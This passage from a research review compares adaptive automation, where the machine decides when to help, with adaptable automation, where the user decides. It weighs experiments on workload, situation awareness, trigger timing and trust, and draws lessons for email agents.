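| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Time to answer a radio call | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

(The first three rows cover the second half of the missions.)

Both kinds of aid were clearly better than none, except that the static aid didn't speed up answers to radio calls. The adaptive aid was also significantly better than the static aid on every measure except the awareness questions. Parasuraman and colleagues report a 54% improvement in noticing icons in one place and 34% in another; an increase from 42.9 to 57.8 is about 35%.

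Better timing can't explain the difference, because the aid came on at the same moment in both conditions. When the load was high, the adaptive rule switched it on for every participant. When the load was low, the aid stayed off for three participants the first time they did the task and for one the second time. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants therefore got exactly the help that they got in the static condition. Leaving out the participants whose aid had stayed off didn't change the statistical results.

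The result could be due to chance. Participants might also have tried harder if they knew that the help depended on their score, but the researchers don't report whether they knew.

De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) ran a better test, because one of their conditions kept the aid on throughout. Students searched for targets with several simulated vehicles and had an aid always, never, or only when they had many vehicles to control. According to O'Hara and Higgins, the adaptive aid did not improve detection, but it produced better results than either alternative for situation awareness, workload, self-confidence and trust, although its advantage in trust over the permanent aid was slight. This is more persuasive because participants preferred an arrangement that gave them less help in total. However, the experimenters set the number of vehicles themselves, so the trigger could not be wrong about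 the load, whereas a commercial agent would have to estimate it.

Hilburn and colleagues (1997) found something similar with experienced air traffic controllers, who are more like the intended users than students are. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) describes the experiment, in which a tool calculated flight paths, detected conflicts between them and suggested solutions. The controllers' workload increased less when the tool was available only in heavy traffic than when it was always or never available.

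### Testing the timing itself

Some of the best support for performance triggers came from Calhoun, Ward and Ruff (2011), whose participants supervised several simulated drones. The system raised the level of automation when a combined score for several tasks fell, and lowered it when the score recovered. Participants analysed images better than with fixed automation and rated their workload lower. In a 2012 follow-up, participants were again faster and more accurate, but the differences in workload and situation awareness were no longer significant.

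Members of the same research group then asked whether the changes themselves had kept people attentive. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) compared participants whose automation changed according to their performance with participants whose automation changed as time passed. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly.

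This weakens the earlier evidence, but it doesn't prove that timing is useless. The experiment could have missed a real difference, and the automation changed significantly more often in the group where it followed performance. If each change distracts people a little, the extra changes may have cancelled out a benefit from better timing. Ruff and colleagues recommended repeating the comparison with yoked controls, who receive another participant's schedule of changes and can't influence it, so both get the same number of changes and the same amount of help.

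Sebok and colleagues (2003) had used this design with students who kept a moving marker on target. The system helped one group when brain signals indicated a rise in workload. A second, yoked group received help on the same schedule as the first, and a third received it at random. O'Hara and Higgins write that the first group tracked better and reported lower workload than the other two. Bailey and colleagues also used brain signals as a trigger, and their experiment is more relevant to who should switch the automation.

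Sebok's result is the clearest evidence that timing can matter. But tracking errors grow within seconds, so timing probably matters more for tracking than for email.

Changes in automation can also affect people when the timing is unrelated to their need for help. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) had students eliminate moving targets while monitoring a second display, and changed the automation on a schedule fixed in advance. O'Hara and Higgins, who date the experiment to 2003, report that the level of automation largely determined how well students did the main task and how aware they were of the situation. Students performed best at low levels and were most aware at intermediate levels. Alternating between automation and manual work mainly affected workload and performance on the second task. Well-timed help can't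 have caused these effects, because the schedule ignored how the students were doing.

Workload may depend more on how much automation people get than on when they get it. Kaber and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with fixed schedules, in which longer periods of automation led to lower ratings of mental load. If the adaptive group in an experiment happens to get more automation, its workload could therefore be lower even if the trigger were worthless.

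### When switching gets in the way

Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) compared no automation, fixed automation and adaptive automation, which responded to the number of targets. Students operated a simulated ground robot, looked for threats and watched a map for changes. When the load rose, their threat detection declined equally with adaptive automation and with none, and declined more with fixed automation. When the load fell, they detected threats best with adaptive automation. The arrangement did not affect how many map changes they noticed or their workload. The researchers suggested that even the easier condition may have been too demanding for a difference in workload to show.

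The follow-up, by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011), was less favourable. More automation helped at both high and low load, but switching it on and off harmed performance when the load was high. They attributed the harm to the distraction of a change when participants were already very busy. Adaptive systems offer most of their help at those times. If the aid is useful at any load, leaving it on avoids the interruption. An email agent that drafts replies all day may therefore be less disruptive than one that starts in the user's busiest hour.

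The direction of the change may also matter. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) had people play *Tetris* with automation that showed where a falling block would land. Switching the automation on or off disrupted the players' mental rotation of the blocks. In the hardest version, they did better when the game switched from manual to automatic than the other way round, and in the easiest version the reverse was true. The changes followed a schedule, so some probably came at bad moments and did more harm than well-timed changes would.

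A switch is worthwhile only if the help lasts long enough to make up for the disruption. Suppose the person loses ten seconds to confusion at each switch and the aid saves two seconds a minute (invented numbers). The aid then has to stay on for five minutes to break even, and one that keeps switching off sooner slows the person down overall.

People also care how the system decides. Miller, Miller and Calhoun (2014) compared a trigger that gave every task equal weight with one that weighted tasks by priority and frequency. Performance and workload ratings did not differ significantly, but participants preferred the weighted trigger and found its changes less disruptive.

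### Which part of the task to help with

The kind of help may matter as much as when it starts. Kaber and colleagues recruited 47 students, seven of them for a pilot study, to test adaptive help with different stages of air traffic control. While doing this task, participants also watched a gauge and corrected its pointer when it strayed. Neglecting the gauge counted as a sign that they were busy, and the system switched on its help. When they attended to the gauge again, the system returned them to manual control.

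Participants coped better with help acquiring information or carrying out actions than with help analyzing or deciding. Help also gave better results than manual control. But the experiment had no condition with permanent help, so it can't show whether switching help on and off was better than leaving it on.

Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, used the same simulation with eight participants. The help took four forms:

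- a line swept around the radar screen and briefly showed each aircraft's route, speed and destination
- a table listed every aircraft and marked those in conflict
- the system also recommended how to resolve each conflict
- the control tower took over aircraft near the airports.

The researchers froze the simulation three times in each trial to ask questions about the aircraft. Participants answered questions about what was currently happening more accurately with the sweeping line than with any of the other three forms of help or with no help.

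In the manual periods after the help stopped, participants landed more aircraft if the system had been helping them with information or analysis than if it had been recommending decisions or taking over aircraft. Perry and colleagues suggest that people who had relied on the recommendations needed time to get used to spotting conflicts themselves. Users of an agent that resolves clashes only during busy weeks could need the same time to readjust whenever it stops.

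Another problem with the trigger was that participants did worse on the gauge when the system was helping with analysis or decisions, probably because those displays took more attention. Since a poor gauge score kept the help on, help that is demanding to use could prolong itself by making the person look overloaded. Perry and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but they report that the decision aid stayed on longer than the other forms of help.

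The two lines of research produced conflicting results about which stage is best to automate for situation awareness. Kaber and Endsley found better awareness when automation helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions. Perry and colleagues found the best awareness when automation helped people acquire information. The tasks were different, and there may be no stage that is best for all of them.

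Taylor and colleagues proposed in 2013 that help should match whatever the task demands most. Sixty undergraduates drove a simulated ground robot along a route while looking out for threats and watching a map for changes, which mainly demanded visual attention. For 31 of them, a sound signaled each change on the map. For the other 29, the system could drive the robot. Participants identified 64% of map changes with the sound on and 44% with it off. The driving aid raised the figure only from 44% to 48%.

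The same experiment compared help that was always on with help that switched on and off with the load. Participants identified 59.7% of changes when the sound was always on and 50.3% when it was adaptive. The drop was smaller with the driving aid, from 43.3% to 40.8%. Threat detection rose from 71.3% to 75.3% with adaptive help. Heart-rate measurements suggested that adaptive switching lowered workload for people with the sound and raised it for people with the driving aid. The sound group's ratings of overall workload were almost identical in the two conditions, at 69.4 and 69.3.

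O'Hara and Higgins summarise this by saying that performance was better with adaptive help than with fixed help when the help matched the demand. That is true of the threats but not of the map changes, which the sound was meant for.

The adaptive condition also had a flaw in its timing. The load changed every six minutes, apart from shorter spells at the beginning and end, and the help changed three minutes later. The researchers chose this long delay to allow for the time a real system would need to detect a change. But it meant that the help was on for exactly half the time under both high and low load, so it was no more likely to be on when people needed it. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about adaptive timing, though it is good evidence that help should suit the task.

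### What the two reviews add

O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improves performance, with exceptions that they couldn't fully explain. Situation awareness improved in some studies but not in others. Many researchers did not specify whether they had measured awareness of the whole system or only of what the automation was doing.

O'Hara and Higgins expected adaptive automation to involve less workload than manual work but more than fixed automation. The second expectation fits poorly with the experiments they describe, since De Visser and Parasuraman, Calhoun and colleagues in 2011, and Parasuraman and colleagues all found lower workload with adaptive automation than with fixed automation. O'Hara and Higgins also warned that most participants were students with little training, working with greatly simplified systems.

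Johnson estimated the size of these effects by combining experiments from 2000 to 2025. The measure was Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two conditions' averages in standard deviations. A positive g means that adaptive automation did better.

| Outcome | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
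| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | wider, with no figures given |

These benefits look useful, but each average mixes comparisons with manual work and comparisons with fixed automation. If most of the benefit came from the comparisons with manual work, adaptive automation could be no better than an aid that is always on. Some of the benefit may also have come from systems that users switched themselves, as in one condition tested by Kidwell and colleagues.

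The figures are also difficult to check. Johnson doesn't list the 35 studies or give a measure of how much their results varied, despite promising such a measure in the method section. The three intervals with figures all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which would be a coincidence if different sets of studies measured each outcome. Two studies that Johnson cites as evidence on workload, by Park and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, are missing from the references. Johnson also suggests that Kaber and Endsley improved monitoring by freeing people at "opportune moments", but they fixed their schedule in advance.

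Johnson reports that triggers based on the person's state had the largest effects and triggers based on performance the smallest, without giving figures for either. This ranking is plausible, because a performance trigger acts late and people may resent a machine that takes over when they make a mistake. However, it doesn't count as evidence without the figures.

The conclusion that adaptive automation protects skills has even less support. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance after the help ended. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

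## Experiments that compare human and machine invocation

Rouse favors adaptive automation because, he argues, an overloaded person can't spare the effort of deciding when to hand work over. To test this, researchers have to compare people who make that decision themselves (adaptable automation) with people whose machine makes it for them (adaptive automation). Few experiments have made this comparison. According to *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025), a 2022 review by Gloria Calhoun of the US Air Force Research Laboratory found about ten publications on adaptive automation for every one on adaptable automation.

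Comparing a group that has a switch with a group that has an adaptive machine is also not enough, because the two groups may get very different amounts of automation. Bailey and colleagues addressed this problem with yoked controls, which makes theirs the most informative experiment on the subject.

### The effort of deciding

Bailey and colleagues ran two experiments with 40 students each, and excluded four students from each experiment because they couldn't manage the tasks. Participants did the tracking, fuel and monitoring tasks from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery at the same time. A simulated system usually corrected the gauges, and participants had to press a key when it failed to. Only the tracking task could switch between manual and automatic control. After 20 minutes of practice, participants worked for three 15-minute periods. At the end of each period, the screen went blank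 and they had to recall the readings on five other instruments. They rated their workload once, at the end of the experiment.

In the first experiment, electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. Every two seconds, software updated an index of engagement based on the ratio of fast (beta) brain waves to slower (alpha and theta) ones. To keep engagement steady, the system automated the tracking when the index rose above the participant's usual level and returned it to the participant when the index fell below that level.

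In the second experiment, participants could press the space bar when they felt their performance slipping, and the computer then did the tracking for 10 seconds. Half the participants in each experiment were yoked controls, who received a partner's schedule of switches.

| | Brain signals | Yoked to brain signals | Space bar | Yoked to space bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
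| Fuel error score | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Tracking error score | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Gauge failures detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Instrument readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |

Only three differences between these groups were significant. Participants with the space bar managed the fuel worse than their yoked controls, and they rated their workload higher than both those controls and the brain-signal group did.

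The comparison with the yoked controls separates the effort of deciding when to get help from the benefit of the help. If one participant pressed the space bar at minute three, the computer did the tracking for ten seconds for both that participant and the yoked partner. Both got the same help, but only the first had to keep checking whether the tracking was getting worse and decide whether to act. The 13-point difference in workload therefore measures that extra effort. It may be an underestimate, because only the participants with the space bar could get help when they wanted it.

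The experiment probably also made deciding more of a burden than it needs to be, since each key press automated the tracking for only 10 seconds. Bailey and colleagues chose that duration because it was the average length of an automatic period in the first experiment. Frequent switching is little burden to participants when software does it, but it is demanding when they have to do it themselves alongside three other tasks. Some participants automated the tracking for up to 40% of the session, which takes 108 presses in 45 minutes, or one every 25 seconds. If each press had automated it for five minutes, four presses would have been enough. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that a longer duration, or one that participants chose themselves, might have suited them better.

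Most participants used the automation only about 7% of the time, though, which takes about 19 key presses in the whole session and isn't much work. For these participants, the burden was more likely having to consider help again moments after deciding against it. An email user who has to decide message by message whether to call on an agent is in much the same position, while one who tells the agent to handle internal meetings all morning decides only once.

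Participants who pressed the space bar more often also did worse on the tracking task and rated their workload higher. Bailey and colleagues took this as further evidence that managing the automation distracts people from their work. But participants had been told to press it when their performance slipped, so bad tracking would have led to more presses even if pressing did no harm. The analysis also appears to count each of the 18 participants three times, once for each period, which makes the link look more certain than it is.

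### Whether the brain signals chose good moments

Bailey and colleagues expected the brain-based system to do better because it would adjust the help to how much work each person could handle at the time. The first experiment doesn't support this, because participants whose own brain signals controlled the automation did not differ significantly from their yoked controls in workload or on any of the three tasks.

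The brain-signal group's workload was 15 points lower than that of participants with the space bar, and the researchers concluded that brain-based systems may have a distinct advantage. But the space-bar group's yoked controls, who got help at moments another student had chosen, had a workload of 60.5, almost as low as the brain-signal group's 58.6. This is most likely because not having to decide lowers workload, however the help is timed, so a simple timer might have worked as well as the brain signals. The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison is between two experiments with different participants and different amounts of automation.

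The brain signals could also have had a benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. The group that used them rated its workload about 5 points lower than the yoked controls did. Because the ratings varied so widely, an experiment would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and Bailey and colleagues had 18.

Earlier studies of the same kind of system had reported clearer benefits. Bailey and colleagues explain that some of those studies compared the system with a version designed to push engagement to extremes, which is easy to outperform. Another study compared it with fully manual tracking and found an improvement of about 15%.

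*Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, a review of this research, distinguishes showing that a measurement is credible from showing what psychological state it reflects, whether that state will lead to harm, or whether a machine should intervene. This distinction may explain the disappointing result, since the index in Bailey's experiment could have measured engagement well and still been a poor guide to when someone needed a break from the tracking task.

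Two accounts of this study report different results for situation awareness. The NASA report scored awareness as the share of all instrument readings that participants recalled correctly, and found no significant difference between the brain-based system and the space bar. The abstract of the journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006), reports better awareness with the brain-based system, but only of "gauge instrument settings". The instruments included both analog gauges and digital displays, so the journal version probably scored the gauges separately and found an advantage that the overall average had hidden, in which case both accounts are correct. The advantage is narrow, because remembering a dial's position is only perception, the first part of Endsley's definition of situation awareness.

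The NASA report did find one effect of timing on awareness. Before the first experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about how complacent they were likely to be towards automation. Those with high scores recalled 55% of the readings, against 73% for the others. The high scorers did especially badly as yoked controls, but recalled about as much as the others when their own brain signals controlled the switching. Matching the automation to a person's state may therefore help people who tend to trust machines too readily. But the researchers tested for many effects, with about nine people in each group, so this result needs repeating.

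### Experiments more favourable to user control

Kidwell and colleagues (2012) found that user control raised workload, as in Bailey's second experiment, but also improved performance on one task and made participants more confident in their decisions. The participants supervised several simulated drones, and the automation helped them analyse images. In some trials the system changed the level of automation according to their performance, and in others they could change it themselves at any time by making a selection in a window.

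In *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, Ruff and Calhoun (2013), who both worked on the experiment, describe the differences in performance as slight. When participants set the level of automation themselves, they were a little better at the separate task of noticing changes and a little slower at analysing images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that setting the level keeps people involved and alert to unexpected events. They attribute the slower image analysis to the work of managing the automation.

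In Bailey's experiment, by contrast, user control worsened performance on the neighbouring task of managing fuel. Kidwell's participants could choose a level and leave it there, while Bailey's used the space bar to get help that soon ran out. Kidwell's participants may also have had a different amount of automation when they set it themselves, since the experiment had no yoked controls. Their choices varied a lot with personality. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, at which the system acted unless they vetoed its recommendation, and less extraverted ones chose a level that required their consent.

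Sauer and colleagues (2012) report the clearest exception to the finding that user control raises workload. Their 36 participants ran a simulation of a highly automated industrial process. One group set the level of automation themselves. The system changed it for the second group in response to events, and for the third in response to performance. After three hours of training, participants worked for four hours, partly in quiet and partly in loud noise, which the researchers used to cause stress.

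No group clearly performed best, but the group with user control managed the system more actively and was more self-confident than the other two. The group whose automation responded to performance had the highest workload, fatigue and anxiety. Johnson suggests that people may worry about such a system taking over when they falter. If so, worrying could take as much effort as they save by not having to decide when the automation takes over.

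Training may also help explain why Sauer's results differ from Bailey's. Sauer's participants trained nine times as long as Bailey's and may have learned when they needed help, so that choosing a level took little thought.

A related experiment from Sauer's group, with 60 participants, addressed Rouse's concern more directly. All the participants controlled the automation themselves, but some chose a level whenever they liked, some were prompted to choose, and some were forced to. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because participants chose more automation when it was noisy. So people under stress did ask for more help, which Rouse doubted they would manage, although noise is a different stress from having too many tasks. Forced choice, where the machine decides when the person must consider help and the person decides how much to have, had a marginal advantage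 over the other two arrangements.

### Choosing once

In the most recent comparison, *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, people assembled gearboxes with a factory robot arm, which held the gears and placed parts. In the adaptive group, a camera tracked the person's head and hands. The robot moved at full speed when they were more than 75 centimetres away, slowed down as they came closer, and stopped at 25 centimetres. In the adaptable group, participants could press one of three buttons to set the robot to 30%, 65% or 100% of full speed. In a third group, the speed stayed at 65%.

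| | Adaptive (6 people) | Adaptable (11 people) | Fixed speed (10 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per gearbox | 320 s | 381 s | 446 s |
| Task demands | 1.83 | 2.52 | 1.70 |
| Absorption in the work ("flow") | 8.46 | 6.91 | 4.68 |

The adaptive group was significantly faster than both other groups. This result means little, because the times measured the robot's movements and the experiment varied the robot's speed. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with the fixed speed is somewhat unfair, since they could have set it higher.

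The ratings are more informative. Participants with the buttons found the work significantly more demanding than those with the fixed speed, although demands were low in every group. Those with the adaptive robot felt significantly more absorbed than those with the fixed speed. The button and adaptive groups did not differ significantly on either rating. Participants with the buttons reported significantly more autonomy than those with the fixed speed, but the adaptive group's average was about as high. The paper suggests that some people in the adaptive group had worked out that they could control the robot by moving closer or further away. If so, the adaptive robot was also partly adaptable for them.

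Participants with the buttons changed the speed only about once on average. Most quickly raised it to 100%, and one never touched the buttons. Like the 19 key presses in Bailey's experiment, this suggests that the extra demand comes less from operating a control than from having one and wondering whether to use it. According to the paper, the extra demand should fade as people get used to the buttons. The ratings partly support this. The gap between the adaptable and fixed-speed groups shrank from 1.1 points in the first round to 0.3 in the fourth, but the gap between the adaptable and adaptive groups was 0.4 in both rounds.

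### Suggestions and overrides

The person and the machine can also share the decision. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) tested two ways for a computer to start helping with simulated air traffic control. Forty people with no experience of the task took part. As in the experiments by Kaber and colleagues, neglecting a gauge counted as a sign of being busy. The computer then suggested a change in the automation in one trial and imposed it in the other.

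Clamann expected suggestions to do harm when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, because considering a suggestion would add to work that was already mentally demanding. The results showed no sign of this. During automated periods, participants performed significantly better when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it.

The machine picked the moment in both trials, so the experiment compares consent with a forced handover and provides little evidence about whether a person should start the change. The result could also reflect when the automation was on. If participants turned down suggestions at awkward moments, automation would have been on only when it suited them, and performance in those periods would look better even if the automation were no more useful. Comparing whole trials would avoid this problem.

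Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, tested a hybrid in which the machine chose the level of automation by default but the operator could override its choice. They designed it because experience with real systems suggested that neither adaptive nor adaptable automation was enough by itself. Participants controlled a simulated robotic arm with the hybrid, purely adaptive automation, purely adaptable automation, or a fixed division of work.

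The hybrid, which lets the operator leave the decision to the machine when busy, improved performance and lowered workload in routine scenarios, and participants preferred it to the adaptive and fixed arrangements. But Li and colleagues write that these benefits came mainly from "excessive use of high levels of automation". The hybrid may therefore have helped only because more automation makes routine work easier. People who rely on high levels of automation may also be worse prepared when it fails, so this reliance could be a disadvantage outside routine scenarios.

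The only difference between the hybrid and adaptive systems was that operators could override the hybrid, so they presumably used their overrides mostly to get more automation. Bailey's students, by contrast, kept the tracking manual more than 90% of the time. This may be partly because Li's operators could get more help with one override, while the students had to ask again every 10 seconds. An agent's designer can therefore influence how much people delegate without changing who has the final say.

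### Calhoun's case for user control

Calhoun worked on the experiment by Kidwell and colleagues, who wrote in 2012 that automatically rebalancing workload might be more effective than user control. Ten years later, Calhoun argued for prioritizing user control in the review *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. According to *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, Calhoun's argument is that people should keep authority over changes in automation because increasingly autonomous systems raise problems of transparency, trust and accountability. Changes that people can't predict or don't find reasonable can also irritate them and make them less aware of the situation, and people may stop accepting the system.

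Calhoun also argued that researchers should spend less effort on perfecting adaptive systems and more on testing adaptable automation with efficient interfaces. The ten-to-one imbalance in publications supports this research priority but doesn't show that adaptable automation works better. *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design* (Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann, 2024) has since tested adaptable automation in air traffic control. The study compared it with static automation, so the results help show whether people benefit from being able to change the automation, but not whether a machine should make those changes instead.

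The main objection to Calhoun is that user control adds to the operator's workload. Efficient interfaces are meant to reduce that workload, and Ruff and Calhoun describe possible designs for drones. In one, the operator calls a "play" by voice, and the system plans a series of automated tasks. In another, the operator bends a line on a map to show where the aircraft should fly next. Drawing the path typically took less than a minute, and Ruff and Calhoun estimated that it would take up 90% less of the operator's attention than flying the same path by hand.

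Both designs reduce the number of decisions, as a standing permission does for an email agent. They also address the most obvious weakness of the space bar in Bailey's experiment. Nineteen drone operators who saw storyboards and a demonstration of the first design thought it promising. But these tests did not compare either design with an adaptive system, so it is still unclear whether a good interface would remove the extra workload or only reduce it.

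*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* is partly a reply to Calhoun, as its title suggests. It concludes that machine control was to some extent better in the simple, highly structured work studied, and that the best choice depends on the task. It also considers the opposite possibility, that people doing routine work might benefit from controlling the robot because making decisions would make the work more interesting. The reply is weak because its clearest result, the time per gearbox, was largely determined by the experiment's design, and the adaptive group had only six people.

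Calhoun's point about accountability doesn't depend on these results either. Even if machine control proved slightly less tiring, an employer could reasonably want a person to make the decision to hand over a task. None of the experiments measured how people judge responsibility afterwards.

### The results side by side

| Study | Comparison | Performance | Workload | Awareness | Confidence, trust or preference |
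| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bailey and colleagues | Space bar or brain signals | No significant difference | Higher with user control | No significant difference overall; better recall of gauges with brain signals | – |
| Kidwell and colleagues | User's setting or performance trigger | With user control, noticed slightly more changes but analysed images slightly more slowly | Higher with user control | – | More confidence with user control |
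| Sauer and colleagues | User's setting, event trigger or performance trigger | No clear difference | Highest with performance trigger | – | More self-confidence with user control |
| *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* | Buttons or distance sensor | Faster with sensor, largely by design | Highest with user control, but significantly higher only than with fixed speed | – | No significant difference in trust |
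| Clamann | Machine suggests or machine imposes | Better with suggestions, in automated periods | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues | Machine with user override, or adaptive, adaptable or fixed | Better with override in routine scenarios | Lower with override in routine scenarios | – | Override preferred to adaptive and fixed |

(A dash means that there is no result to compare.)

The most consistent result is that people find the work more demanding when they have to decide about automation themselves. This supports the first half of Rouse's argument, that deciding takes effort. The second half, that the machine should therefore decide, is less clear, because the effort didn't reliably lead to worse results. No experiment found that machine control clearly improved overall performance, apart from the robot's speed. Two experiments also found that people were more confident when they were in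 control, but neither showed that this confidence was justified.

The other findings each depend on one experiment. Only Bailey and colleagues separated the effort of deciding from the amount of automation. Kidwell's experiment didn't, so the higher workload it found could partly reflect how much automation participants chose. Only Sauer and colleagues found that a performance trigger makes people anxious, and only Li and colleagues tested an override.

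It is also hard to know how far the results apply to experienced users. In a debate with Kaber about research on levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 studies in an influential meta-analysis had any participants who weren't students, and one of those four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. Bailey's students were clearly still learning. They recalled 50% of the instrument readings after the first period in the first experiment, 66% after the second and 77% after the third. They may have found the space bar tiring partly because they didn't yet know when they needed it.

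Short sessions may miss how people eventually use a system. *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, compared several triggers and ways of adapting. The division of work between person and machine took more than 30 minutes to settle, which ruled out any conclusion about the main effects of the triggers or the ways of adapting. Most of the session in Bailey's experiments would have been over by then. Someone who uses an email agent every day for a year has far more time to learn when to call on it, and also to stop thinking about the choice.

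The small groups make it especially risky to treat "no significant difference" as "no difference". A comparison of six people with eleven, as in the gearbox experiment, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.5 standard deviations. That is three times the average effect on workload in Johnson's meta-analysis. Machine control could therefore make performance moderately better or worse, and these experiments would usually have missed the effect.

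## Studies of how well people choose what to hand over

If users decide when an agent takes over, the result depends on how well they choose. A user who hands over delicate replies and writes routine ones themselves may do worse than one who hands over messages at random. To choose well, users have to judge how well the agent would do the task, how well they would do it themselves, and whether handing it over is worth the trouble.

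### Trust and self-confidence

The best-known account of how people make this choice comes from John Lee and Neville Moray. Lee's 1992 doctoral dissertation under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports experiments in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could use the plant's three automatic controllers or do the same work by hand. They rated how much they trusted the controllers and how confident they were in their own manual control. Lee also introduced faults to see how the ratings and choices changed.

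Lee and Moray found that people tended to use the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves, and to work by hand when the reverse was true. Suppose a user rates their trust in the email agent at 7 out of 10 and their confidence in their own handling of difficult clients at 8. They will probably write to those clients themselves. If a bad week lowers their self-confidence to 5, they may start giving these messages to the agent, even though it has not improved.

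Trust, self-confidence and each person's general leaning towards manual or automatic control together explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much participants used the three controllers. Lee's time series model also drew on what happened in earlier trials, so these percentages don't show how much ratings of trust and self-confidence could predict by themselves. The personal leanings corresponded to participants' general attitudes to automation. A fault affected trust over several trials, and participants checked a controller more often when they distrusted it.

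Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, found a similar pattern in three newer experiments. In the first, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task. They used the automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low, but they did not use it more when the work was harder, and their self-confidence didn't change with the difficulty. In the second, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed only between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, use depended on how demanding the work felt. People may therefore fail to ask for help with a harder task because they haven't noticed that it is harder.

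Trust alone is a poor guide to who will use automation. Patton averaged the correlations from earlier studies between people's trust in automation and their reliance on it, and got 0.15, which means that trust explained only about 2% of the differences in reliance between people. Three of the correlations, all slightly negative, came from a 1992 article by Lee and Moray.

This is consistent with Lee and Moray's finding, because the correlations compare people with one another and leave out self-confidence. One user may trust an agent more than a colleague does but use it less, because that user trusts their own work even more. A company that surveys its customers' trust in an agent will therefore learn little about which of them will delegate.

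When a fault leaves too little time for a person to choose, trust can't determine whether automation takes over, though it may determine whether the person then resists it. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, studied adaptive automation that can make decisions in an emergency. They considered such automation necessary for safety but were unsure whether people would accept it. In 2000, the same researchers studied trust and self-confidence in managing urgent faults.

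### Misuse and disuse

A person who follows Lee and Moray's pattern will choose well only if both judgements are accurate. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, use "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for using it too little. Misuse can lead people to stop monitoring the automation or to make biased decisions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, illustrate misuse with a ship that ran aground and disuse with automatic controllers that paper mill operators rejected.

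A user can have perfectly calibrated trust in an agent and still make the wrong choice about what to hand over. Suppose the agent handles 90 messages in 100 correctly, and the user handles 80 but believes they handle 95. Their trust in the agent is accurate, but they keep all the messages and make ten more mistakes per 100 than the agent would. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) relates use of an aid to the difference between its reliability and that of manual work. Research on trust in AI pays much more attention to the aid's reliability than to the user's.

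People commonly rely on decision aids both too much and too little. Rovira's participants followed bad recommendations from an aid that was usually right, which is misuse. But Patton cites several experiments in which people working with an aid were less accurate than the aid would have been alone, because they rejected correct recommendations. People use an aid that is right 80% of the time more often than one that is right 60% of the time, but they usually underestimate how reliable the aids are. Simply encouraging users to trust agents more, or less, would therefore help some and harm others.

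Fatigue can also distort the choice. Inagaki cites a 1993 experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, in which tired participants were less likely to switch automation on even when they were supposed to use it. This fits Rouse's worry better than Sauer's finding that people asked for more help when it was noisy. Noise may make people aware that conditions are bad, whereas tiredness develops slowly and makes any extra step less appealing. In another experiment by Harris and colleagues, user control was less beneficial than machine control when the workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. But in an earlier experiment by Hancock, Arthur and Caird, participants managed resources more efficiently when they could decide whether to automate a tracking task than when it was always manual or always automatic.

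### When it makes sense to leave a good aid off

Some apparent disuse is sensible, because switching automation on has drawbacks. In *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kirlik (1991) analysed an experiment in which people flew a simulated scout helicopter and also typed commands for four other helicopters. When the pilot turned to the keyboard, the scout stopped unless its autopilot was on. The autopilot flew at no more than 75% of the scout's top speed and used more fuel.

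The designers expected people working alone to switch the autopilot on before typing and fly by hand the rest of the time, but none of the five did. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly ever used it. The other two used both modes, but were no more likely to use the autopilot while typing than at other times.

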